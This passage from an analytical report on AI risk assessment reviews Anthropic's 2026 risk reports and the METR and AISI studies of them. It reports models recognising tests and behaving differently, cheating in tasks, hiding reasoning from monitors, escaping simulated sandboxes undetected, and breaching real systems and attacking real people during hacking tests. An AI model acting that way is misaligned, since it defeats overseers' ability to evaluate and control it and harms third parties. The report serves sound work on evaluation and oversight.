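Numerical limits also let a reader show how a disagreement affects the conclusion. A regulator who thinks the staff are too optimistic might replace the upper limit of 25% with 50%. The limits then multiply to 1,500, so the argument for general release fails unless the developer can defend a lower figure. If the record used "low" instead of numbers, she could only say that she was less confident than the company.

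A drawback of the record for the developer is that "less than 15%" sounds more alarming than "low", especially to readers who mistake an upper bound for an estimate. The summary should state that 15% is an upper bound.

### Working time

With the test results already in hand, a team of four might need about 80 hours of work in total:

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Word the question, then list and rank the uncertainties | 20 |
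| Interview four experts about the evidence and their ranges | 24 |
| Calculate the bound and check it | 8 |
| Describe the unquantified uncertainties and the findings that would change the conclusion | 8 |
| Write the record and have an outsider review it | 20 |

This estimate allows two hours per interview, towards the lower end of the one to five hours that PBL gives for NUSAP interviews, plus time to prepare. A team that prefers a workshop should allow a day to a day and a half. Formal expert elicitation can easily take months or years, according to PBL, so a developer should save it for inputs that could determine several release decisions.

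The tests take far more time than the record. If each of the 300 testers worked for eight hours, as in the study by Yu and colleagues, the uplift study alone would take 2,400 hours. The record adds only 80 hours and makes it possible to use the results properly.

### A short form for urgent releases

Sometimes a team has a day. It can then make the single overall judgement that Benford and colleagues allow in urgent cases, using the standard probability ranges and informal elicitation. PBL likewise accepts a "back of the envelope" use of NUSAP in which assessors score their own evidence. Two people could fill in the following form in about three hours each. Suppose the same developer wants to release an updated version of the agent on Friday:

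| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | As in the full record, for the updated agent |
| Three largest uncertainties | Who can get past the safeguards; how much the update adds; how well defenders cope |
| Overall judgement | 0–33% probability of over 1,000 extra intrusions |
| Weakest important evidence | Staff survey on safeguards, strength 0.33 |
| Left out, and assumption | Newcomers (none); holding back in tests (none); defenders' use of the agent (none) |
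| Would change the judgement | A published way round the safeguards |
| Expires | After 30 days, or at the next update |

The two assessors should write down their probabilities separately before comparing them, and record the wider range on the form if they differ. They should not shorten the form by dropping the entry on omissions, since a rushed team is more likely than usual to have omitted something.

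In this example, the range extends above the board's limit of 20%. The updated agent can therefore go to vetted customers on Friday, but general release has to wait for a full record.

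## Judging a published statement: Anthropic's 2026 risk reports

Reviewers of a real risk report seldom get a numerical limit to test, so they have to work out which question the developer answered, what evidence it used, and whether that evidence supports the answer. Anthropic's company-wide reports of February and August 2026 are good practice examples because outsiders have reviewed both and the company has since corrected part of the first.

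### A survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covers four threat models, including automated research and development (R&D). Anthropic worries that AI able to do most of the work of advancing a technical field could upset the balance of power between countries or, if it had dangerous goals, cause a catastrophe by itself. The company rated this risk "very low" because Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, could not fully automate such work. Anthropic used AI research, the field it knows best, as an early proxy for other fields.

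Anthropic's automated tests no longer gave much support to this conclusion. Opus 4.6 scored close to the maximum on most tasks in one internal set of AI research problems. On another set it scored 0.613, when a score below 0.6 would have led Anthropic to rule out that the model matched an entry-level researcher. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether there was a more than 50% chance that better tools could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of them thought there was.

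The wording of the conclusion also varies. In the summary, Anthropic describes Opus 4.6 as "far from" fully automating R&D, but in the main text it says the model is "not at (or very close to)" that point. Anthropic first says this is enough to consider the risk "low", then rates the risk "very low" two pages later.

### METR's objections

METR examined this reasoning in its April 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and concluded that the evidence was inadequate. Its strongest objection is that the lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 2% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45%. Anthropic could have published the same result even if all 16 had believed the chance was 40%.

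METR rated this fault "significant" and the small sample only "minor". That ranking is right, because even 1,600 answers to the same question would have shown only that people put the chance somewhere between 0% and 50%.

Five of the 16 had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that anyone had applied strong pressure. But following up only on answers that implied more risk can only reduce the number of worrying answers. Anthropic could have avoided this by also questioning some of the other 11.

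One of the five never answered the question directly, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to correct this and to state that the survey had asked only about "modest" improvements to the model's tools. METR published two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood and one that allowed for these changes.

The survey's wording may have influenced people too. Staff read that the survey was a main input for "ruling out or in" the next safety level, and the crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work, based on its own trials with software developers. Answers to another survey question somewhat support this doubt, since staff estimated that the model raised their productivity by anywhere from 30% to 700%. Some of that range could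 be real variation between jobs, but a survey alone cannot separate it from error.

A better survey would still have left a gap in the argument. METR pointed out that AI could speed up research enormously without automating all of it, for example by doing the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate R&D and that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but it marked itself "uncertain" about whether the first claim was enough to establish the second.

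METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence outside the report, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports that the model was automating any dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed if it had only the report's evidence. Some of the evidence that persuaded METR did not exist when Anthropic released the model, so METR's agreement in April does not show that the company had good enough grounds in February.

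METR recommended using a larger sample, wording the questions more neutrally, and either offering an answer such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage. It also suggested tracking signs that might show a change earlier, such as spending on AI research and how efficiently developers use computing power.

### Acceleration in the August report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as of 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. The company does not intend to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

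This time Anthropic's threshold for automated R&D was a doubling of the pace of AI progress due to automation, which it treats as an early warning. It most fears self-reinforcing progress equivalent to an effective scale-up of a thousandfold or more within a year. This kind of threshold can account for partial automation, which METR had said was missing from the February argument.

Anthropic also used a new test, made up of research problems its staff had already solved. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, Model 2 found the root cause of 62.8% of the problems, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could replace its research staff. That threshold is a judgement, but other people can compare it with later models' scores and with what those models turn out to do, which they couldn't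 do with the survey.

Anthropic rated the risk "low", with less confidence than before. METR then studied the question with access to extensive unpublished data. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but called it "plausible" that the July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic believed its research had become significantly faster but not twice as fast. This disagreement is more informative than the agreement because it concerns a defined quantity that both sides can try to measure.

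### Three kinds of misalignment

The August section on misalignment covers harm that a model causes through its own improper motives or reasoning. It excludes honest mistakes, which the February version had included. Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that remains after its safeguards, and divides it into three parts:

R = R(covered) + R(uncovered) + R(engineered)

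Covered risk comes from misalignment that arises on its own and does harm through one of eight listed pathways, such as a model doing poor work on safety research or copying itself to an outside server. Uncovered risk comes from misalignment that also arises on its own but does harm in some other way. Engineered risk comes from misalignment that a person or an AI system planted.

Anthropic then splits covered risk into three classes of misalignment and treats each as a product:

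R(covered) = Σ pᵢ × hᵢ × uᵢ

For each class i, p is the probability that such misalignment occurs, h is the expected harm if it does, and u is the fraction of that harm the safeguards fail to prevent. "Known" misalignment is misalignment the company has reason to think its models already have. The other two classes cover severe misalignment that the company doesn't know about. "Pervasive" misalignment would appear across a wide range of inputs, while "context-dependent" misalignment would appear only in conditions so narrow that testers could miss it.

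| Class | Probability (p) | Expected harm (h) | Fraction not prevented (u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, rated together with the harm | Low, rated together with the probability | Low |

Anthropic rates engineered risk outside covered risk as "low". For uncovered risk, it argues that its threat modelling is "sufficient", meaning that the eight pathways include the ones that matter.

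Mowshowitz points out that the formulas are true by definition, and doubts that anyone can measure their terms. The formulas are still useful because they expose a missing term, the size of the harm without safeguards. Suppose the probability of pervasive misalignment is 0.5% and safeguards would fail to prevent 30% of the harm. The expected toll is 15 deaths if the harm without safeguards would be 10,000 deaths, and 150,000 if it would be 100 million. Both cases fit the ratings in the table. Anthropic may have assumed that the harm would be extreme and relied on the low probability, but then the probability must be extremely small, and the term "very low" has no upper limit.

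The formula for the total also creates a problem for the headline. A sum of risks cannot be smaller than its largest part, so if engineered risk is "low", the total cannot be "very low" on the same scale, as Mowshowitz also noticed. Anthropic may have used "low" loosely to mean "low or less". If it had defined a range for each term, it would have had to specify which it meant.

Mowshowitz also objects to how much the assessment relies on the eight pathways. A developer that lists eight dangers and finds an answer to each has not shown how well it would cope with a ninth, because it prepared for the eight. Kaplan and Garrick would have put the unlisted dangers in a separate category and given that category a probability. Calling the list "sufficient" is a judgment about the threat modelling, not an estimate of the risk from dangers missing from the list.

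### Why "very low" became "low"

In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company's explanation, which cited recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but chose the higher label because it had become less certain.

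This sounds contradictory, but it can be sound arithmetic. Suppose the company is 95% confident in an analysis that puts the risk at 0.01%, and thinks there is a 5% chance that the analysis is wrong in a way that makes the risk 1%. (The figures are invented.) The overall probability is

0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 1% ≈ 0.06%

That is six times the central estimate, and 84% of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. If the company had put the probability of such an error at only 0.5% before the incidents, its earlier total would have been about 0.015%. The increase in its doubt would then have quadrupled the estimated risk without changing any step of the main argument.

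Since Anthropic defines risk as expected harm, its doubts about its own analysis belong in the rating, and it was right to raise the rating to account for them. "Very low" describes the central case, and "low" describes the average over everything that might be true. Readers need both ratings because the two sources of risk require different work. Better safeguards against the listed pathways would reduce the 0.01%, but only checking the analysis could do much to reduce the 0.05% that comes from the 5% doubt about it.

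Readers can't tell any of this from the new label alone. Axios reported the change under a headline about rising AI risks, and a reader could reasonably have concluded that the models had become more dangerous. They may have, but what Anthropic reported was that it trusted its analysis less. A sentence such as "our best estimate is unchanged, but we now think it more likely that our analysis is wrong" would have prevented the confusion. According to The Next Web, an internal review called the decision to raise the rating "genuinely contested", with senior people at the company on both sides.

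The cybersecurity incidents are a good reason for doubt because they concern detection as well as behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during hacking tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Anthropic found the first three cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic found the fourth case, from January, only in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The wider search is reassuring about these incidents, but for months nobody had noticed that the tests were connected to the internet.

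Anthropic also rated the harm from known misalignment before it had studied some of the relevant evidence. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a hacking test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic published the risk report ten days later and disclosed that it had not yet reviewed the transcripts. Its own study, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), came out in October.

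### Claims that can fail together

The first of the eight claims in the misalignment section is that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate and control them. Much of the later argument is that if the models were badly misaligned, Anthropic would have seen signs of it. This holds only if the models cannot hide those signs. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims fail if the first is false.

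This matters most for the claim that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", which Anthropic supports with four lines of evidence. Experience with earlier models and the company's assessment of the current ones each support a judgment of "unlikely", while experiments with deliberately misaligned models and a study of the training process each support "somewhat unlikely". No single line supports "very unlikely", so the conclusion depends on how the four combine.

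Suppose that an assessor starts from even odds, that each "unlikely" line would by itself lower the probability to 20%, and that each "somewhat unlikely" line would lower it to 30%. In odds, these are 1 to 4 and 3 to 7. If the lines are independent, the assessor can multiply the odds:

(1/4) × (1/4) × (3/7) × (3/7) ≈ 0.011

The probability falls to about 1.1%. But all four lines depend at least partly on misbehaviour being visible. Suppose the assessor, having seen the evidence, still thinks there is a 10% chance that the models can hide it, in which case the four lines are worthless and the probability goes back to 50%. The result is then

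0.90 × 1.1% + 0.10 × 50% ≈ 6%

More evidence of the same sort would hardly help. Even if it lowered the 1.1% to zero, the total would still be 5%.

The argument about safeguards has the same weakness. Anthropic reasons that a model would probably need many harmful actions to cause a catastrophe, and that monitors would catch at least one. If a model makes 50 attempts and monitors have an independent 10% chance of catching each, the probability of catching at least one is 99.5%. However, the company acknowledges that its monitoring leaves out some uses, and that a sufficiently aware model could predict which ones. A model that acted only there could make all 50 attempts without the monitors catching any. If there is a 20% chance that the model can do this, the probability of catching it falls to about 80%.

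Strong covert capabilities would therefore raise both the probability of unknown misalignment and the fraction of harm that safeguards miss. Multiplying separate ratings for the two understates the risk, because both are high in the same cases.

Anthropic supports the first claim with tests in which models were poor at reasoning without writing their thoughts down and at disguising their actions. This evidence is real, but a training mistake has weakened it. In some training episodes, the process that scored the model's answers also had access to its written reasoning, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good. Mowshowitz quotes the company's estimates of how often it trained on such episodes, which are 5.1% for Claude Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. More than once, Anthropic believed it had removed nearly all sources of this leak and then found more.

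Anthropic lists four limitations of the section. Covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, models may recognise tests more often than it believes, abilities and inclinations may change suddenly as models grow, and some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. These are the right worries, and the first two directly affect whether the evidence is informative. Mowshowitz complains that the company concedes several of his objections in this way but leaves its conclusions unchanged. That is a little harsh, because Anthropic raised the overall rating to account for uncertainty. But it did not connect each limitation to the ratings that depend on it, so a reader can't tell how much each one contributed to the increase.

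Mowshowitz thinks the risk is "definitely at least 'low'" and leans towards "medium", but he notes that no strict definition separates these words. He and Anthropic may therefore disagree about how large the risk is, or only about where "medium" begins.

### Corrections, reviewers and numbers

The August report also corrects one of February's ratings. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later searched these exchanges and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it still raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low" and judged it more likely that other such gaps exist.

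The contractors' conversations had not changed in the meantime. Anthropic had been like the person in Kaplan and Garrick's example who reaches into a mailbox without knowing there is a snake inside. In February it had not considered these platforms as a source of risk, so the error was in the context of the assessment, and a confidence interval for the filters would not have revealed it. Few developers publish corrections to their old ratings, and this one gives readers some evidence of how reliable Anthropic's "very low" has been.

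Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review the draft, with access to internal documents and messages. In 24 minutes the model produced a generally favourable review with some pointed criticisms, which the company published and called fair. The model wrote that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports", and that Anthropic had removed every detail of an incident that was among the most informative about the models' alignment. A model is a poor judge of its own safety, but these criticisms are specific enough for people to check. Outsiders, though, cannot check the one about the incident, or tell whether the missing details would change their view of the rating.

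How far a human reviewer's agreement confirms the report's conclusions depends on what the reviewer could see. Jurkovic and colleagues based their October review of the misalignment section only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test its reasoning but not the evidence behind it. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, although it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR had much wider access for its November review of automated R&D, so its support for "low" counts for more.

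Anthropic did use numbers in one part of the August report, where, according to Mowshowitz, it estimated the chance of a catastrophe from novel biological weapons in three steps: a 1–10% chance that a given group seriously tries to develop one, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or releases it by accident. Multiplying the lowest figures gives 1 in 200,000 for each group, and multiplying the highest gives 1 in 500. Mowshowitz cites totals of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which correspond to ten such groups.

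The top of this range is 400 times the bottom, so the estimate is very uncertain. Mowshowitz thinks the figures for the first and last steps are too low given the historical record, and asks how many groups Anthropic had in mind. Anyone who agrees can substitute other figures. For example, if half of the groups would try, the top of the range rises from 1 in 50 to 1 in 10. Critics can't do the same with the misalignment rating because it has no figures to change.

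## Where these methods stop working for frontier AI

Anthropic could have fixed many of the faults in its risk reports by defining "very low" and rewording a survey. Other difficulties come from frontier AI itself, and careful writing would not remove them. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most AI risk management standards predate frontier models and address narrower systems, and that the technology changes too fast for a stable scientific consensus to form.

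### Evidence that expires

A frequency estimate becomes more reliable as cases accumulate, provided they all involve the same system. A factory can add this year's accident record to last year's if its machines have not changed. When an AI developer replaces a model after a few months, the new one may behave differently even if its name is almost the same, so the count has to start again.

Successive models can differ greatly. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that AISI's testers needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours in the next, roughly a 40-fold improvement. An assessor who kept using the older figure would have overstated the risk. Old evidence about dangerous abilities tends to understate it, because abilities usually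 grow.

Reports can be out of date on the day they appear. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* relied largely on evidence up to 20 August 2025. By the time the report was published in October, Anthropic had released two newer models that it did not cover, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. The August 2026 report had a gap of only a month, but Mowshowitz thinks that now seems long, though it would have seemed fine a year earlier. Developers could shorten the gap by spending less time on review, at the expense of scrutiny.

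When a new model replaces an old one, assessors also have to redo the pedigree scores for the existing evidence on several criteria, not only age. The tools that brought out the old model's full ability may not bring out the new model's, and an outside laboratory's confirmation of the old results doesn't extend to the new model.

A developer can partly solve this problem by reusing evidence about attackers, defenders and its own security, which often outlasts a model, and renewing only the rest. It can also report what has changed since the last assessment. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists an alignment risk update "as a delta" among the contents of the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Reporting changes saves time, but small increases compound. If each of ten updates raises the risk by 20%, and the developer dismisses each rise as immaterial, the final risk is about six times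 the original (1.2¹⁰). A developer that reports changes should therefore also restate the absolute level of risk regularly.

### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. Further gains in ability then hardly change the score. Suppose an improvement multiplies a model's odds of solving each question by nine. A model that solved 50% of the questions would then solve 90%, but one that solved 98% would solve 99.8%. On a test of 100 questions, chance typically moves a score of 98% by about 1.4 points, so testers could easily miss the improvement in the second model.

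Saturation is the biggest problem when assessors need an upper limit on a model's ability. A low score on a good test is some evidence that the model lacks the ability, but a score near 100% shows only that it can do at least what was tested, so assessors have to estimate the upper limit by judgement.

In August 2026, Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of the internal Model 2 because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as quoted by Axios. Such saturation was also why the company had relied on a staff survey in February, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Opinions usually have a weaker pedigree than measurements, so the evidence got worse as the models became more capable.

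Replacement measures may give different results. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 led Mythos 5 by only 1.5 points on a general capability index, or about a month of progress, but by 12.5 percentage points on Anthropic's test of research problems that its staff had already solved. He suspects that Anthropic had not given Model 2 the broad skills that the index measures. An assessor with only the index could have missed a large gain in the ability that mattered for automated research.

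Harder tests help until models master them too, but a scale with no maximum stays useful for longer. For its December 2026 study *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, AISI graded mathematics problems by how long a strong competition student would need to solve them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes without writing out any working. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. A percentage score could have hidden much of that difference. But such scales depend on estimates of human performance, which are hard to make once few people can solve the problems. New tests also start with a low validation score, because nobody has yet compared their results with events outside the laboratory.

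### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a chemical in a toxicology study, a language model can pick up clues that its task is artificial and may act differently as a result. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, 凤凰网 reports, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

A model can consider that it may be in a test without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic has tried to measure the effect on actions by having an AI judge score the findings of tools that read a model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this method linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema found little or no estimate of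 how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much.

That missing estimate determines what a passed test is worth. Suppose assessors think there is a 10% chance that a model would cause serious harm in real use. A harmless model always passes their test. A harmful one fails 90% of the time, unless it recognises the test and behaves well. If the model passes, the probability that it is harmful becomes:

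| Chance that a harmful model recognises the test and behaves well | Probability that the model is harmful, after a pass |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.8% |
| 96% | 9.7% |

The last row is only an illustration, because AISI's 96% measures something weaker. In that row, a pass gives the assessors almost no new information. To find out which row applies, they would have to test the model, and it might recognise that test too. They are therefore uncertain about the evidence as well as the model, and more runs of the same kind will not reduce either uncertainty.

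Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 depended on Anthropic's belief that the model's ability to deceive did not reach "the level of invalidating our evidence". If that belief is wrong, the favourable test results are much weaker evidence.

There are early signs that a model's awareness of being tested changes its results. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment, which peralice calls very tentative, that gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. A tester relying on the Fable 5.1 result would have wrongly expected the line to make little difference to Fable 5.2.

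The error can also go the other way, if a model behaves badly because it thinks nothing is real. AISI investigated this after Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people during a hacking test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated repeats of the test, the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A developer therefore can't dismiss bad behaviour just because the model wrote that it was in a simulation.

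Experts who have the transcripts can still disagree about what they show. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in this setting, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or awareness of the test. Better training would lower the risk in real use, but awareness of the test might not.

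Researchers often detect a model's awareness of being tested by reading its reasoning, and that method is getting weaker. GPT-6 Astra's 40-minute problems show how much a model can now work out without writing anything down. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. If AISI's 96% figure fell to 50% for a later model, that model could be wondering about tests less often or writing such thoughts down less often.

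Monitoring in real use is the natural backup, but it is weakening too. AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can reach) while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, against less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complex actions. But in the technical report behind these results, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they had expected.

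The available solutions are only partial. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation. This preserves the value of failures as evidence, but not of passes. Developers can also run the same task with and without signs that it is a test, and publish the difference. This would show directly whether a model meets Anthropic's standard for Claude, which is allowed to notice a test but should behave consistently anyway. However, the comparison covers only the signs that testers think to vary. The remaining doubt belongs in the conclusion as a condition, such as "provided that the model behaves in use as it did in our tests".

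### Very small probabilities

A perfect record supports a weaker claim than many people expect. If each trial has a probability p of failure and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with a perfect record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives the "rule of three":

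p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. If that were the true rate, 3,000 trials would still produce no failures about one time in twenty. A model that performs 10 million such tasks a day could therefore fail 10,000 times a day without contradicting the result. Supporting a limit of 1 in a million would take 3 million trials without a failure. For a yearly probability of catastrophe, each trial is a year, so supporting a limit of 1 in 1,000 by observation alone would take 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

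Even these limits assume that the trials are independent. If the 3,000 trials consist of 30 scenarios run 100 times each, and the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, the testers have made only 30 independent observations, and the limit is about 1 in 10. The trials also count only for the model tested, so 3,000 trials without a failure on each of ten models do not support a limit of 1 in 10,000 for an eleventh.

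The limit also applies only to conditions like those in the trials, and those conditions can matter more than the number of trials. Anthropic found four break-ins in its search of about 481 million transcripts, a rate of one in 120 million, but all four came from hacking tests built by the same outside partner. In AISI's hacking test, where Anthropic notes that the testers had deliberately enabled internet access, the rate was nine runs in 43, or about one in five. The two searches covered different models and counted somewhat different behaviour, but those differences hardly explain a 25-million-fold gap in the rates. Most of the 481 million transcripts came from situations in which nothing like this could happen.

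Waiting for real outcomes doesn't help much either. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly probability of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 10,000. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99.0% according to the first and 99.9% according to the second. Ten such years would therefore favour the second forecaster by a ratio of only 1.009 to 1, although the two estimates differ by a factor of ten.

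Engineers usually deal with this problem by testing parts of a system. If a catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail, and each safeguard passes 300 trials, the upper limit on each one's failure rate is 1 in 100. Multiplying these limits gives 1 in a million after 900 trials, instead of the 3 million needed to test the whole system. But this calculation assumes the safeguards fail independently, and they may not, since a model that can get past one may get past them all.

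Theory can replace some of the trials. Barrett and colleagues note that moving from everyday reliability to that of aviation takes a massive increase in rigour and evidence, and that where uncertainty is extreme, the evidence may consist of structural and theoretical arguments. For example, a model on a computer with no network connection can't attack a distant company over the internet. Nobody has to test the model to establish this, but somebody must check that the computer really is disconnected, as Anthropic's incidents showed. No comparable theory yet explains what goals a model has.

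### One company in every role

In European food safety, the company that wants to sell a product, EFSA's assessors and the officials who decide are all separate. A frontier AI developer usually fills all three roles, and it earns money if the assessment favours release.

A developer can distort an assessment of its own model without being dishonest. People who have spent months building a model may interpret mixed evidence in its favor, and they also choose which doubts appear in the summary. Mowshowitz expects that if a model crosses a developer's threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the result. The change may be reasonable, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the developer would have accepted the same argument before it had a product to release.

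No outside authority has set a level of practical certainty for these decisions, and the level affects how much testing is enough. To support an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate, a developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure at 95% confidence and 4,600 at 99%. A developer that hasn't chosen a level in advance can stop testing when the results look good.

Outsiders also see only part of the evidence. In its pilot report, Anthropic said it had removed text that would help people misuse AI, and commercially sensitive text whose publication would not benefit the public enough. These are sensible reasons, but readers can't rate the pedigree of evidence they can't see. A reviewer with access to the evidence can do this for them. METR received an unredacted version of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) discusses both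 the redactions and whether the information was adequate.

In late 2026, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its risk assessments. The six evaluators use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

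Evaluators inside a company could fix several of these weaknesses. They can watch a model during training, so their evidence need not be a month old when the developer releases the model. They can check how the developer set up its tests, question staff whose answers the report leaves out, and score evidence that has to stay secret. Most importantly, they could write the assessment and leave the decision to the company, which would bring AI closer to the European arrangement for food safety.

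Whether this happens depends on terms that were still unsettled in the autumn. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The company pays Accenture itself, although it thinks pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators and had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, despite public promises of editorial independence. The companies worry about exposing trade secrets, but these can include facts that a reader needs to judge the risk. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

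Governments have not set a standard for developers to meet. AISI wants to help develop technical standards with the industry, but says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not trying to impose requirements. Without an outside standard, auditors can check only whether a developer followed its own rules. A regulator could help by setting the required level of certainty, even if it left the testing to others.

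### Which methods still work

The table rates each method against these five conditions. "Fails" means the method may still produce an answer, but nobody can defend that answer. "With changes" means assessors can still use the method if they make the adjustment named. Methods that produce a number have the most trouble with very small probabilities. Methods that describe what is unknown, or compare options without an agreed probability, work better.

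| Method | Short-lived models | Saturated tests | Models that may recognise tests | Very small probabilities | Developer as its own assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-defined question | With changes: name the version | Works | Works | Works | With changes: outsiders approve the wording |
| Test frequencies | With changes: restart the count | Fails as an upper limit | Fails when the model passes | Fails | With changes: outsiders repeat the tests |
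| Two-level simulation | With changes: renew the inputs | With changes: estimate upper limits by judgement | With changes: treat recognition as one unknown shared by all tests | Fails | With changes: outsiders check the inputs |
| Probability bounds | With changes: add an expiry date | With changes: widen the ranges | With changes: state good behaviour outside tests as a condition | Fails | With changes: set the decision limit beforehand |
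| Expert elicitation | With changes: repeat it for major releases | With changes: ask for wider ranges | With changes: ask about recognition separately | Fails | With changes: include outside experts |
| Conditional conclusions | With changes: recheck the conditions | Works | Works | Works | With changes: outsiders look for omissions |
| Robust decision making | With changes: update the scenarios | Works | Works | With changes: compare the worst outcomes | With changes: outsiders help set the goals |
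| NUSAP scores | With changes: score again | Works | With changes: add a criterion for recognition | Works | With changes: outsiders do the scoring |
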